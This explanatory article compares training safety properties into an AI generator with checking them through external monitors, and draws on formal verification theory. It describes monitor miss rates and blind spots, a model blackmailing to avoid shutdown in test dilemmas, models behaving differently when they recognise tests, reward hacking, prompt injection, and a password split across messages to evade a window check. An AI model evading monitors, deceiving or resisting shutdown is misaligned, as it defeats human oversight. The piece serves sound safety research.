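# Which safety properties can be trained into a generator and which need an external checker

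## What is the difference between training a property in and checking it from outside?

Developers have two broad ways to make an AI system behave safely. They can train the generator, the model that produces the text or actions, until it behaves as they want, or they can add something separate that inspects its outputs and stops the bad ones. Anything that judges the generator's outputs is a checker, though papers also use the words verifier, filter, guard and judge. Most systems in use rely on both training and checking. Developers cannot yet promise that training alone will make a system do what they intend, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

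Which method suits which kind of behaviour is easier to discuss with a case in hand. Take an office assistant that handles a firm's mail and payments under five rules:

- (A) Never put a password in a message.
- (B) Never pay out more than 1,000 a day.
- (C) Send nothing after the user revokes access.
- (D) Treat like applicants alike.
- (E) Never help one person assemble a fraud through several accounts.

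Rules B and C adapt two policies from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical paper built around a similar assistant. Ray's cap applies to each recipient separately, while rule B caps the day's total.

### How a model generates, and what training changes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given all the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run of the network is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. The model also takes actions by writing tokens. To pay a bill, the assistant writes a "tool call", a line of structured text with a recipient and an amount, and the surrounding software carries it out. The full sequence of messages and actions in one run of the assistant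 is called a trajectory.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and they normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

One way to train a property in is imitation. Developers collect examples of good behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each token in the examples more probable given the tokens before it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The tests placed the model in invented dilemmas where it could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined such an opportunity lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The assistant made the right choice in both sets of transcripts tested, but including its reasoning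 about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%.

The other method, reinforcement learning, needs no example to copy. The generator produces answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists three sources for the score: human feedback, answers that a program can verify, and rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria for a language model to assess. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, points out that a program running a set of tests returns the same score every time and is unaffected by flattery. A reward model trained to predict human preferences only approximates them, and the generator can learn to exploit its errors. For the office assistant, a short program could grade rule B by adding up payments. Rule D is much harder to grade that way, because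 someone would first have to decide what makes two applicants alike.

Imitation and reinforcement learning both change how likely each output is, but neither makes any output impossible, because the network's last step gives every token a probability above zero. A rare failure becomes likely over enough messages. If the assistant leaked a password in one message out of 1,000, independently each time, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 messages would be about 63%.

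Developers can also write a rule into the prompt, which shifts the same probabilities without changing the weights. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) does not count this as enforcement, because an agent instructed to "never send emails without approval" becomes less likely to propose an unapproved email, but nothing stops the email if the agent proposes it anyway. By that standard, training does not enforce anything either. The standard is strict, though, and a generator may still follow a rule without being forced to. How often it does has to be tested by experiment.

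### When a property counts as internalised

A generator has internalised a property if it maintains that property with no checker running. Being able to recite a rule is not enough, because a model can still break it. Kutasov and colleagues took this risk seriously when they trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. Models that recalled the constitution better also answered open-ended questions about values better and resorted to blackmail less often, so they concluded that the models were "somewhat" internalising the content. The word "somewhat" is fair, since the models still answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about their own.

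A model can also learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training examples. When the same researchers trained on scenarios built like their test, the test score improved, but the results of a broader automated audit did not. They then tried a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of this data improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on the broader audit. A developer can therefore learn how far a trained-in property extends only by testing it in situations unlike the training data.

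### Five distances from the generator

An external checker bases its verdict on something other than the generator's own forward pass or the generator's own report. In practice, some checkers are more external than others. Five common kinds can be roughly ordered by their distance from the generator, though this order is a convenience and not an established scale.

The check closest to the generator is a second pass by the same model. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic described in 2023, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Self-review can help a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the answers in the advice dataset to fit the constitution, the model they trained on the data misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%. But because the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict, an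 error of judgement is likely to appear in both. The same project ran into a similar problem when the researchers used a learned preference model to choose training examples. The results were poor, and the researchers thought this was because the preference model, much like Claude itself, was a bad judge of proper conduct in those dilemmas.

A probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a logistic regression, that takes the generator's activations as input and returns a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system intervenes before generation continues. A probe needs very little extra compute because the generator has already produced the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier and perform better. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*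 (2026) instead reports that probes alone perform worse than language-model classifiers, so developers often pair the two. The papers may disagree partly because the second covers cyber misuse, where defending a computer system is hard to distinguish from attacking one. A probe only partly fits the definition of an external checker, because the classifier is separate from the generator but all its evidence comes from the generator's forward pass.

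The next kind of checker is a separate model. AISI notes that one frontier agent now typically monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example. Claude Code is a coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier approves or blocks its riskier actions in place of the user. The classifier is itself a Claude model, so much of its independence comes from what Anthropic withholds from it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the agent's own prose, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones (false alarms). On a small sample of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, it let 17% through (misses). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger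 but wrongly taken an earlier remark by the user as consent.

Fixed program code cannot be persuaded to break its rule. ToolFence, one of the systems in the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), checks whether an agent's calls stay within an assigned budget, which is very nearly rule B. Such code can block only the actions that pass through it, so a cap on the payments tool does not stop a purchase that the assistant makes through a web page. The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes a check that the agent chooses to call, and may skip, from one that every action has to pass, and only the latter gives a guarantee that others can verify.

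A human checker is the most independent of the generator, sharing neither its weights nor its code, but that does not make people the best checkers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The overall rate may well be too low for a careful owner, because the testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of the prompts they get, which does not suggest close reading. Anthropic continues to recommend human review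 for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

A checker that is further from the generator is therefore more independent of it, but not necessarily more accurate. For this reason, developers often combine several kinds of checker. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence for the company's internal agents that runs from activation probes to a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent and finally a human response. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar combination for tool-using agents, with spending caps, content filters and human approval for irreversible actions.

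### Grading in training and standing guard in use

The claim that a property "needs a checker" can mean that examples alone would not teach the property, so training requires something to score the generator's attempts. It can also mean that the property will not hold in use unless something monitors the generator.

A checker that grades a model's outputs for training does its work before release and is not part of the finished system. The language model that screened the transcripts for Kutasov and colleagues was one such checker. Another is used in the later phase of Constitutional AI, where an AI guided by the principles picks the more harmless of the model's answers. Anthropic still uses Claude and its 2026 constitution to produce training data. A checker that runs while the system runs is usually called a monitor. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can prevent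 harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automatic safeguards or human review. Timing is critical for mail and payments, because a warning that arrives after a transfer does not recover the money.

The same code can be used to train a property in or to check it from outside. Suppose a programmer writes code that adds up an assistant's payments for the day and compares the total with a limit of 1,000. If the code is used to score the assistant's practice runs during training, the released assistant will tend to stay under the limit without a check. If the code instead runs before each payment, it blocks any transfer that would break the limit, whatever the assistant has learned.

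Errors have different consequences in training and in external checking. A guard that misses a violation lets that violation through. A grader that misjudges a whole type of violation rewards it, and what the generator learns from that reward affects every later session. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because of the grader's mistakes. This leads to "reward hacking", where the generator gets the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A guard that wasn't used in training isn't exposed to that search, although a human attacker may still look for its mistakes.

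Using the same checker to train a property in and to check for it afterwards makes the check less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on scenarios that resemble their own test, because doing so makes the test worse at detecting misalignment while leaving much of the misalignment in place.

### What a judge would have to see

To check rule A, a judge needs the outgoing message and some way to recognise a password, and recognising the password may be the hard part. Ray says that a similar policy, against mailing personal data to strangers, needs a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal data, while a program can check a spending cap or a revocation exactly.

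Checking Rule B takes only arithmetic, but the judge needs a running total of payments and a reliable clock. A payment of 600 in the morning and one of 500 in the afternoon are each allowed, but together they break the rule. If the assistant made the two payments in separate sessions, neither trajectory contains the total.

Rule C depends on whether the user has already revoked access. An email sent a minute after the user revokes access can match, word for word, one sent a minute before. Access rules that apply to each request separately cannot express this difference, so *VIGIL* (2026), a monitoring system for agents, adds conditions on order and history and applies them to the whole run.

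The judge cannot tell from a single run whether the assistant followed rule D. Suppose the assistant turns down a job applicant with five years' experience, in a polite letter with plausible reasons. Nothing looks wrong until the judge compares the file with that of a similar applicant whom the assistant invited to interview. If there is no such applicant, the judge has to run the assistant again on the same file with, say, a different name.

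With rule E, one account asks for an invoice template, another asks how a particular supplier words its letters when it changes banks, and a third asks who approves payments at a specific firm. Each request has honest uses, and a judge who read any one session in full would probably pass it. To catch the fraud, the judge needs to see all three sessions and know that one person holds all three accounts, which isn't in any of the transcripts.

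## What makes a property local or global?

A judge can check rule A one message at a time, but rule C depends on an event that may have happened hours earlier. Computer scientists who verify programs have exact definitions for this kind of difference, most of them older than language models. The definitions treat a run as a sequence of symbols from a fixed set. For the office assistant, the symbols could be the characters it sends, or whole events such as "pay", "send" and "revoke".

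### Rules that a sliding window can check

*On Locally Checkable Properties* (Kupferman, Lustig and Vardi, 2006) defines a class of properties that a checker can test by looking at only a short stretch of a run at a time. A property is k-checkable, for a whole number k, if there is a list of allowed sequences, each k symbols long, such that a run has the property exactly when every stretch of k consecutive symbols in the run is on the list. A property is locally checkable if it is k-checkable for some k.

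Suppose the firm has a single password, "swordfish", and rule A forbids the assistant to send it. The list holds every nine-character string except "swordfish", and a checker slides a nine-character window along the outgoing text, so rule A in this form is 9-checkable. If the symbols are events, "log each payment immediately" is 2-checkable, because the list only has to leave out pairs in which something other than "log" follows "pay".

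The list has to accept every good run as well as reject every bad one. A list with no window containing "send" would reject every run that breaks rule C, but it would also reject runs in which the assistant sends mail while it still has access.

A monitor for a k-checkable property needs little memory because it stores only the last k symbols, however long the run becomes. When a new symbol arrives, the monitor adds it to its record, drops the oldest and looks up the resulting window. Several rules can share one record, so a monitor for 100 rules with windows of at most 50 symbols stores only 50 symbols. For these reasons, Kupferman and colleagues consider the class particularly suitable for checking systems while they run.

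"Answer every complaint eventually" is not locally checkable, because an answer may come after any delay. "Answer every complaint within ten steps" is 11-checkable, because the list leaves out every window of 11 steps that begins with a complaint and contains no answer. Kupferman and colleagues note that designers can often replace an open-ended promise with a fixed time limit.

### What a finite part of a run can show

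Local checkability is a special case of an older idea. In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described safety properties, under which some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, put this formally. A property P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair. In symbols, where σ is a run, σᵢ is its first i steps and β is any continuation:

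σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Every locally checkable property meets this definition, because nothing that happens later can remove a bad window from a run. Rule B meets it too, because once a payment takes the day's total past 1,000, nothing later can undo the violation.

This sense of "safety" is narrower than the ordinary one. "Correct every false statement you make" may protect users, but it is a liveness property, not a safety property, because the next message could always contain the correction. Any finite opening part of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property, so no finite part can violate it. Alpern and Schneider's examples include termination and a guarantee that every request is eventually served.

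Many requirements mix the two. "Send the report eventually, and do nothing but audit work until then" forbids other work before the report (safety) and demands that the report go out (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs splits like this. Their proof uses topology, but the idea fits in a few lines:

- Let S contain every run whose finite opening parts all have some continuation in P. S is a safety property: if a run is outside S, one of its opening parts has no continuation in P, and every run that begins with that part is outside S too.
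- Let L contain every run in P and every run outside S. L is a liveness property. If a given opening part has a continuation in P, the resulting run is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S, and therefore in L.
- A run that is in both S and L must be in P, and every run in P is in both.

The split matters for enforcement, because a gate that blocks actions can prevent a bad event but cannot make a good one happen.

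### Rules about several runs

Rule D, on treating like applicants alike, falls outside this scheme because no single run violates it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a category that covers such rules. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by all the runs it can produce. Whether one run is acceptable can therefore depend on the system's other runs.

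The easiest hyperproperties to check are those for which a few runs can prove a violation. A property is 2-safety if every violation shows in the finite opening parts of at most two runs, and no continuation or additional run can repair it. (The 2 counts runs, not steps.) Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys logics that express such properties by ranging over runs. Rule D could read, in that style:

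∀π ∀π′: file(π) = file(π′) → decision(π) = decision(π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, and "file" means the application without the applicant's name. Two runs on the same file violate the rule if one ends in a rejection and the other in an invitation.

Clarkson and Schneider proved that a checker can reduce a rule such as "changing only the applicant's name must not change the decision" to an ordinary safety property by treating two runs as one. Each step of the combined run pairs a step from each application, and the checker looks for a difference between the decisions. This test may be too strict for a language model, which can reach different decisions on the same file by chance, even if the name plays no part.

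Some violations involve more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that stores a secret as several shares, and an outsider needs every share to reconstruct it. If there are three shares, the system can leak the secret by releasing a different one in each of three runs. If a rule covers secrets with any number of shares, there is no fixed limit on how many runs a checker may need to compare. Rule E is similar because a fraud may take three sessions or 30.

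For other hyperproperties, no finite sample of runs can prove a violation. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is "the average response time over all runs is at most one second." However slow the runs so far have been, enough quick ones could still bring the average down to one second. The same reasoning applies to a rule that the assistant must invite equal shares of men and women over all its runs. Fairness between similar individuals therefore belongs to a different class from fairness between group averages.

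A hyperproperty can also require that a matching run exist. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa discuss a confidentiality rule that requires every run to look to outsiders like some run that started from public information. A monitor that has found no match cannot report a violation, because the next run might be one. They give the monitor a function that constructs candidate runs, so that it can search for a match instead of waiting.

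Blocking outputs can even break a hyperproperty. In another of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely each time. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. If a filter removes the two fixed choices, the system always outputs the secret, although every remaining run was already possible. Removing runs cannot break a 2-safety rule such as rule D, because it cannot create a bad pair.

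### Why no window can check rule C

Rule C is global, even though it looks about as simple as "log each payment immediately". No list of windows can check it, whatever the value of k. It is still a safety property, because nothing can undo an email that the assistant has sent after losing access. Clarkson and Schneider also classify as safety a rule of the same form, that a program may not write to the network after reading a file.

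To see why, assume that revocation is permanent, set k to 3 and consider this run:

revoke, work, work, work, send

The run breaks the rule. It contains three windows of length 3: "revoke, work, work", "work, work, work" and "work, work, send". The first two also occur in the run "revoke, work, work, work", in which the assistant sends nothing after losing access. The third occurs in "work, work, work, send", in which the user never revokes access. Both of those runs obey the rule, so a correct list has to include all their windows, which means it also accepts the bad run.

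For any other k, a bad run can have k steps of ordinary work between "revoke" and "send". No window of k steps can then hold both events, and every window in the bad run again occurs in a run that obeys the rule.

A cleverer judge would not help if it still saw only k steps at a time and had no memory of earlier windows, because every window in the bad run also occurs in one of the good runs. Guessing barely helps either. If such a judge assesses each window independently and raises a false alarm on each of the two good runs 1% of the time, it will catch the bad run at most about 2% of the time.

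### One extra bit

The rule becomes local if each step carries one extra bit, which is 1 if the user has revoked access by then and 0 otherwise. A checker that sees only two neighbouring steps at a time can apply three tests:

1. A "revoke" step must have bit 1.
2. After a step with bit 1, the next step must also have bit 1.
3. A "send" step must have bit 0.

Any run that obeys rule C passes if its bits are correct, but a run that breaks the rule fails no matter what bits someone writes beside it. The table shows three attempts to label the bad run.

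| Bits | revoke | work | work | work | send | Failed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3: "send" has bit 1 |
| False from the third step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2: a 0 follows a 1 |
| False throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1: "revoke" has bit 0 |

The checker could keep the bit itself, which would make it a monitor with a small memory. But the tests work equally well if the generator writes the bits, because a false bit cannot prevent them from detecting a violation. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a language model can reliably track such a fact in its own working memory.

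The same method works for other safety properties. Gumm shows in *Another Glance at the Alpern-Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness* that in systems that move from state to state, a set of forbidden pairs of successive states characterises a safety property. The state can include any information about the past needed to apply the rule, up to the whole history of the run.

The amount of information each step needs varies greatly between rules. Rule B needs the day's total so far. If payments are in whole units, that total has 1,001 permitted values, from 0 to 1,000, which fit in ten bits. "Never pay the same invoice twice" needs far more, because each step has to record which invoices the assistant has already paid. That takes 10,000 bits if there are 10,000 possible invoice numbers. All three rules are global when the checker sees only short windows of events, but rule C needs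 much less added information than the invoice rule to become local.

### Certificates

The extra bit is a small certificate, information attached to an output that lets a checker verify a global property locally. Computer scientists developed the theory of certificates for networks where each machine communicates only with its neighbours. A single run is a line of steps, but agents that hand work to one another form a network, so the theory could apply to them too.

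In *What Can Be Computed Locally?*, Naor and Stockmeyer defined the network version of a window list, which they called a locally checkable labelling. Each machine has a label from a finite set, and a labelling is valid if every machine's surroundings, out to a fixed distance, match an entry on a finite list. A standard example is colouring, in which no two neighbours may have the same colour, so each machine only has to compare its colour with its neighbours'. *Is a LOCAL algorithm computable?* (2026) describes these labellings as perhaps the most popular way to define a reasonable class of network problems.

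A labelling that is easy to check locally may still be hard to produce locally. Naor and Stockmeyer cite a proof by Linial that machines in a ring cannot find a valid three-colouring in constant time, although each machine can check a finished one by comparing its colour with those of its two neighbours. This is hard because the machines choose their colours simultaneously. A program that colours a line from left to right, as a language model writes text, only has to avoid the colour it used last.

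Other network properties need a certificate. Feuilloley (2019), in *Introduction to local certification*, gives the example of distinguishing a line of computers from a ring. Suppose there are five computers, and each has information only about itself and its direct neighbours. All five should accept if they form a line, and at least one should raise an alarm if they form a ring. Every computer in a ring has two neighbours, as does a computer in the middle of a line, so every local view in the ring also occurs in some line. The task is therefore impossible without a certificate, for the same reason that a window cannot check rule C.

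Now pick one end of the line and label each computer with its distance from that end: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Each computer applies one of two tests:

- A computer with label 0 must have exactly one neighbour.
- A computer with a larger label d must have one neighbour with label d − 1, and its other neighbour, if it has one, must have label d + 1.

The line passes. A ring fails with any labels, because the computer with the smallest label always fails a test. If its label is 0, it fails the first test because it has two neighbours. If its label is larger, it needs a neighbour with a smaller label, and there is none. The labels are also short. Five computers need three bits each, and a million computers need only 20 bits each.

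In *Proof labeling schemes*, Korman, Kutten and Peleg generalized this arrangement as a pair of algorithms, one that assigns the labels and one that uses them to verify the property. In *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing*, Göös and Suomela (2016) state two requirements for a certificate. If the property holds, there must be a set of labels that every machine accepts (completeness). If it does not hold, every possible set of labels must be rejected by at least one machine (soundness).

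Soundness means that the checker need not trust whoever writes the labels. Feuilloley contrasts certificates with "advice", labels that the machines accept without checking. If an AI agent writes the note "the user has not revoked access" and the checker accepts it without checking, the note is only advice. It becomes part of a certificate if the checker can compare it with the steps on either side and detect a lie.

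Göös and Suomela sort network properties by how many bits per machine a certificate needs. One bit is enough to prove that a network splits into two groups with no links inside either group, because the bit can indicate the machine's group. The number of bits grows with the logarithm of the network's size for proving that no such split exists, and with the square of its size for proving that the network is symmetric. No property of a connected network needs more than that, because every machine could receive a complete map of the network. Feuilloley suggests using certificate size as an intuitive measure of locality, with smaller certificates indicating more local properties.

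Certificates can also add up numbers across a network, which would help if the assistant spread its payments over several sessions. The method uses a spanning tree, a set of links that connects every machine without forming a loop. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (2026) describes a version in which each machine's label gives the root of the tree, the machine's parent and its distance from the root. Feuilloley explains that each machine can also record a subtotal for its branch and check it against its own number and its children's subtotals. If each session were a machine in such a tree, the root would hold the day's total and could compare it with 1,000. This works only if the tree includes every session, because a session outside the tree could spend money that the total doesn't include.

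### When the rule depends on meaning

All these results assume exact rules over fixed symbols. Clarkson and Schneider's rule about files and networks takes as given one test that recognises a file read and another that recognises a network write. That is reasonable for ordinary software, because the operating system handles both operations. But the office assistant's checker often has to interpret text to determine which event has occurred.

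Interpretation can make a local rule global. If a user writes "my new password is blue heron", two ordinary words become a secret. Whether a later email about a blue heron breaks rule A then depends on that message, which may be thousands of steps back. Listing the current passwords beside each step would make the rule local again, but the new password first has to be detected. The assistant could also send one letter of "swordfish" in each of nine messages, with other text in between. No nine-character window would contain the password, but the recipient could still reassemble it.

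A fallible judge also weakens the guarantee. The formal definition requires a good run to pass in every window, so even rare errors add up over a long run. At the auto-mode classifier's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 55% of harmless runs with 200 actions would contain at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. Combining the verdicts would require a suspicion threshold, which the formal definition does not need. The impossibility proof for rule C is more robust because it relies only on the judge receiving the same evidence in good and bad runs, so better judgement could not make up for the fact missing from the window.

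Certificates still help when a rule depends on meaning, but they no longer settle whether the assistant followed it. Suppose the assistant must get the user's consent before deleting files and must attach the message giving it. The judge can then read one message instead of the whole session, but it still has to decide whether that message gives consent. The auto-mode classifier failed most often at this decision.

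A proof also covers only the events its model includes. In *Security Science (SecSci)*, Pavlovic and Seidel (2025) describe security protocols that attackers broke after release, although expert committees had analysed them for years and agreed they were secure. The proofs were usually sound, but the weaknesses lay in details the models left out. Pavlovic and Seidel argue that attackers look for ways to make a proof's assumptions false. The proof that one bit is enough for rule C assumes that every revocation appears in the run as a "revoke" event. If the user revokes access by telephone and nobody records the call, the bit stays at 0 and the assistant's next email passes all three tests.

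## How much must a judge see to assess each kind of behaviour?

A judge who never learns that the user revoked access by telephone lacks a fact, and thinking harder won't supply it. Whether training can secure a behaviour depends largely on who has such facts and when. Four questions bring this out:

1. What must a judge see to tell good conduct from bad?
2. Does the generator have that information when it acts?
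3. Can someone with a wider view grade the behaviour during training?
4. Is the generator itself under suspicion, so that its good conduct in tests is weak evidence?

The classification built on these questions draws its parts from published work, but no paper appears to combine them, and its predictions are untested conjectures. Existing taxonomies tend to sort failures by other criteria. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for training guard models, labels each unsafe run by the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the harm that could result. Those labels help diagnose a failure, but they don't indicate how much of the record a judge needs to find it.

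### What the judge needs and what the generator has

A judge may need one exchange (a request and its reply), a whole session, several runs side by side, or facts that appear in no transcript. A whole agent session includes what the agent did as well as what it said. If the office assistant writes "I have refunded the customer", the message does not show whether any money moved or who received it. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, therefore records requests, tool calls, results, replies and effects on the computer system in a single sequence.

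The generator may lack information that a judge needs to assess its behaviour. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The assistant shares all three files, including a "Team Reference Sheet" that only HR and management may read. Neither the request nor the file's title mentions the restriction. Five models broke company policy in 90% to 98% of 60 such cases, although a system prompt that discouraged "unnecessary questions" probably raised those rates. Giving the models the company's general rules, but no facts about particular files or people, lowered the average violation rate from 95% to 41%. Part of that drop may be due to general caution, because the rate does not count needless refusals.

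Wu and Gong also compared two external checkers. One searched the visible text for telltale words and figures and judged 69% of the runs correctly. The other had a database of the hidden facts and judged 93% correctly. The researchers gave it a complete database, but a real firm would have to assemble one from several systems.

A generator can sometimes comply with a rule without seeing everything a judge needs to see. A judge has to compare two applications to catch a breach of rule D, on treating like applicants alike. The assistant needs only one, because it can decide on the qualifications in the file and ignore the name. Under rule B, the daily cap of 1,000, a payment of 500 is right if the assistant has already paid out 400 that day and wrong if it has paid out 600, but in a new session it may not be able to tell which is the case. So the test for question 2 is whether some fixed way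 of responding to what the generator sees would satisfy the rule. Deciding on qualifications alone would satisfy rule D, but the only fixed response that would satisfy rule B is to refuse almost every payment.

Requests from strangers are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves. It suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message and choosing the best reply to all of them, which makes replies "more like policies than individual choices". This works when one reply suits nearly everyone. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can answer. But some help is so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse it.

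A judge may not be able to recognise a phishing email from its text alone. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that such an email can read like any other, because the malicious part is the web page it links to or the attachment it carries. A model that sees neither can avoid helping only by refusing to write ordinary emails as well.

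### What grades and tests can establish

During training, developers can have information that no judge would have after deployment. They can plant a secret in a practice run and search the output for it, submit the same job application under two names, or ask questions whose answers they already have. The generator then learns from grades based on more information than it has itself.

A judge's grades help train a generator only if the generator can act on them. If the grade for a payment depends on a total that the generator never sees, training can make the generator pay less often but cannot teach it which payments to make. Nobody sees enough to grade some behaviours, such as giving advice that, over a year, leaves a user less able to think for themselves. Training then has no target, and an external checker would lack the same information.

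Grades and tests also show only how the generator behaves while someone is grading or testing it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains that applying the results to real use assumes the generator follows much the same policy there. One test transcript can fit several policies that differ sharply outside the test. More tests usually reduce this doubt, but they stop helping if the generator recognises tests and behaves differently because of it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that such a model can look safer partly because it recognises the test.

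Suppose one model in 100 has a serious hidden fault. If faulty models fail half of all tests, independently each time, a model that passes ten tests has about a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty. But if faulty models recognise every test and always pass, the chance stays at one in 100 however many tests the model passes.

Question 4 does not require proof that a particular model is deceptive. The constitution says that AI training is "still far from perfect", so a given version of Claude could have harmful values. It gives this as a reason for people to remain able to find and correct such faults.

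### Four classes and their predictions

The answers sort behaviours into four classes according to what it should take to secure them.

A behaviour should be trainable from single examples if one exchange shows whether the generator behaved well, the generator has enough information to comply, and it is not under suspicion. For such behaviours, training on individual replies should sharply lower the failure rate on ordinary requests, including topics missing from the training data, with no checker running. A grader that sees more than one exchange should add little. This prediction is wrong if many failures survive such training and a grader that sees more exchanges removes them. It does not cover attackers who search for a prompt that causes a failure, because training does not make any output impossible.

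Other behaviours should be trainable only with a grader that sees more than a single exchange. The generator can comply, but one exchange doesn't show whether it has. Adding examples that each look fine should leave the fault roughly unchanged. A grader that reads whole sessions, compares runs or has the right answers should reduce the fault, and the improvement should last after grading stops. Examples selected by someone with this wider view count as graded. The prediction is wrong if unselected examples work equally well, or if the fault returns as soon as grading stops.

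A third class needs stored state at run time, because the right action depends on a fact the generator can't see. Larger models and more training should not close the gap while the fact stays hidden. For exact rules, this claim is close to a theorem, for the same reason that no short window can check rule C, but it could still fail in practice if the surrounding text often reveals the fact. Giving the generator a record of the fact should close most of the gap without changing the weights. That is less certain than the claim about training, because the generator may ignore the record.

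The remaining behaviours need a separate checker, either because the generator itself may not be trustworthy or because it can't safely be given the missing information. If the generator may not be trustworthy, we expect it to behave better in tests it can recognise than in real use, and we expect training on those tests to improve its score more than its behaviour in use. If it can't be given the information, we expect training on single requests to reduce misuse only by making it refuse more innocent requests. These predictions are wrong if models that can recognise tests behave no worse in real use, or if training reduces misuse without more refusals of innocent requests.

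### Twelve behaviours sorted

The table assumes an assistant that sees its own session, remembers nothing from other sessions and shares no log with other agents.

| Behaviour | What a judge must see | Can the generator comply on what it sees? | Can a grader assess it in training? | Is the generator under suspicion? | Predicted need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly dangerous instructions | One exchange | Yes | Yes | No | Single examples |
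| Priority of instructions | One exchange, with the author of each part marked | Yes | Yes | No | Single examples |
| Drift in long conversations | The whole session | Yes | Yes | No | Wider grader |
| Sycophancy | The right answer, or replies to users with different opinions | Yes | Yes | No | Wider grader |
| Unequal treatment | At least two runs | Yes | Yes | No | Wider grader |
| Calibration | Many answers and the truth about each | Yes | Where the truth is known | No | Wider grader |
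| Leaked secrets | The message and a list of secrets | Often not | Yes | No | Stored state |
| Spending limits | The running total and a clock | No | Yes | No | Stored state |
| Harm from several agents together | Every agent's actions | No | In simulations | No | Stored state, shared |
| Misuse split over accounts | All the sessions and who owns the accounts | No | Rarely | No, but the user is | Separate checker |
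| Deception | The message, the facts and evidence of what the generator took to be true | Yes | Only lies that the grader can detect | Yes | Separate checker |
| Different conduct under test | Runs from tests and from real use | Yes | No, because the generator may treat training as a test | Yes | Separate checker |

Working instructions for a bomb are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a judge needs to see only the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Priority of instructions matters when instructions conflict, as when a web page tells the assistant to ignore its owner. A judge needs to see only one exchange to assess this, because it contains both instructions and shows which one the assistant obeyed.

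A judge must read the whole session to assess drift. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests models with a conversation that moves gradually from password tips to taking over someone else's account. Each request is close to the one before, but the generator has the whole conversation and can detect where it is heading.

To assess sycophancy, a judge needs an answer key or a comparison, because praising a business plan is sycophantic only if the plan doesn't deserve it. In crude cases, the transcript is enough. For example, one of Petrova and Burden's users spends $150 to win each customer, who then pays $30 a month for about two months. The business loses about $90 per customer whatever the founder's credentials, so the judge can see from the transcript that the plan doesn't deserve praise.

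A judge must compare runs to detect unequal treatment, as the formal definition of rule D requires, but the assistant can comply with the rule while handling a single file. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so a judge needs many answers to assess it. A model that gives one wrong answer with 90% confidence may still be well calibrated, but if it is right in only 60 of 100 such answers, it is overconfident. Clarkson and Schneider's limit on average response time must also be judged across many runs.

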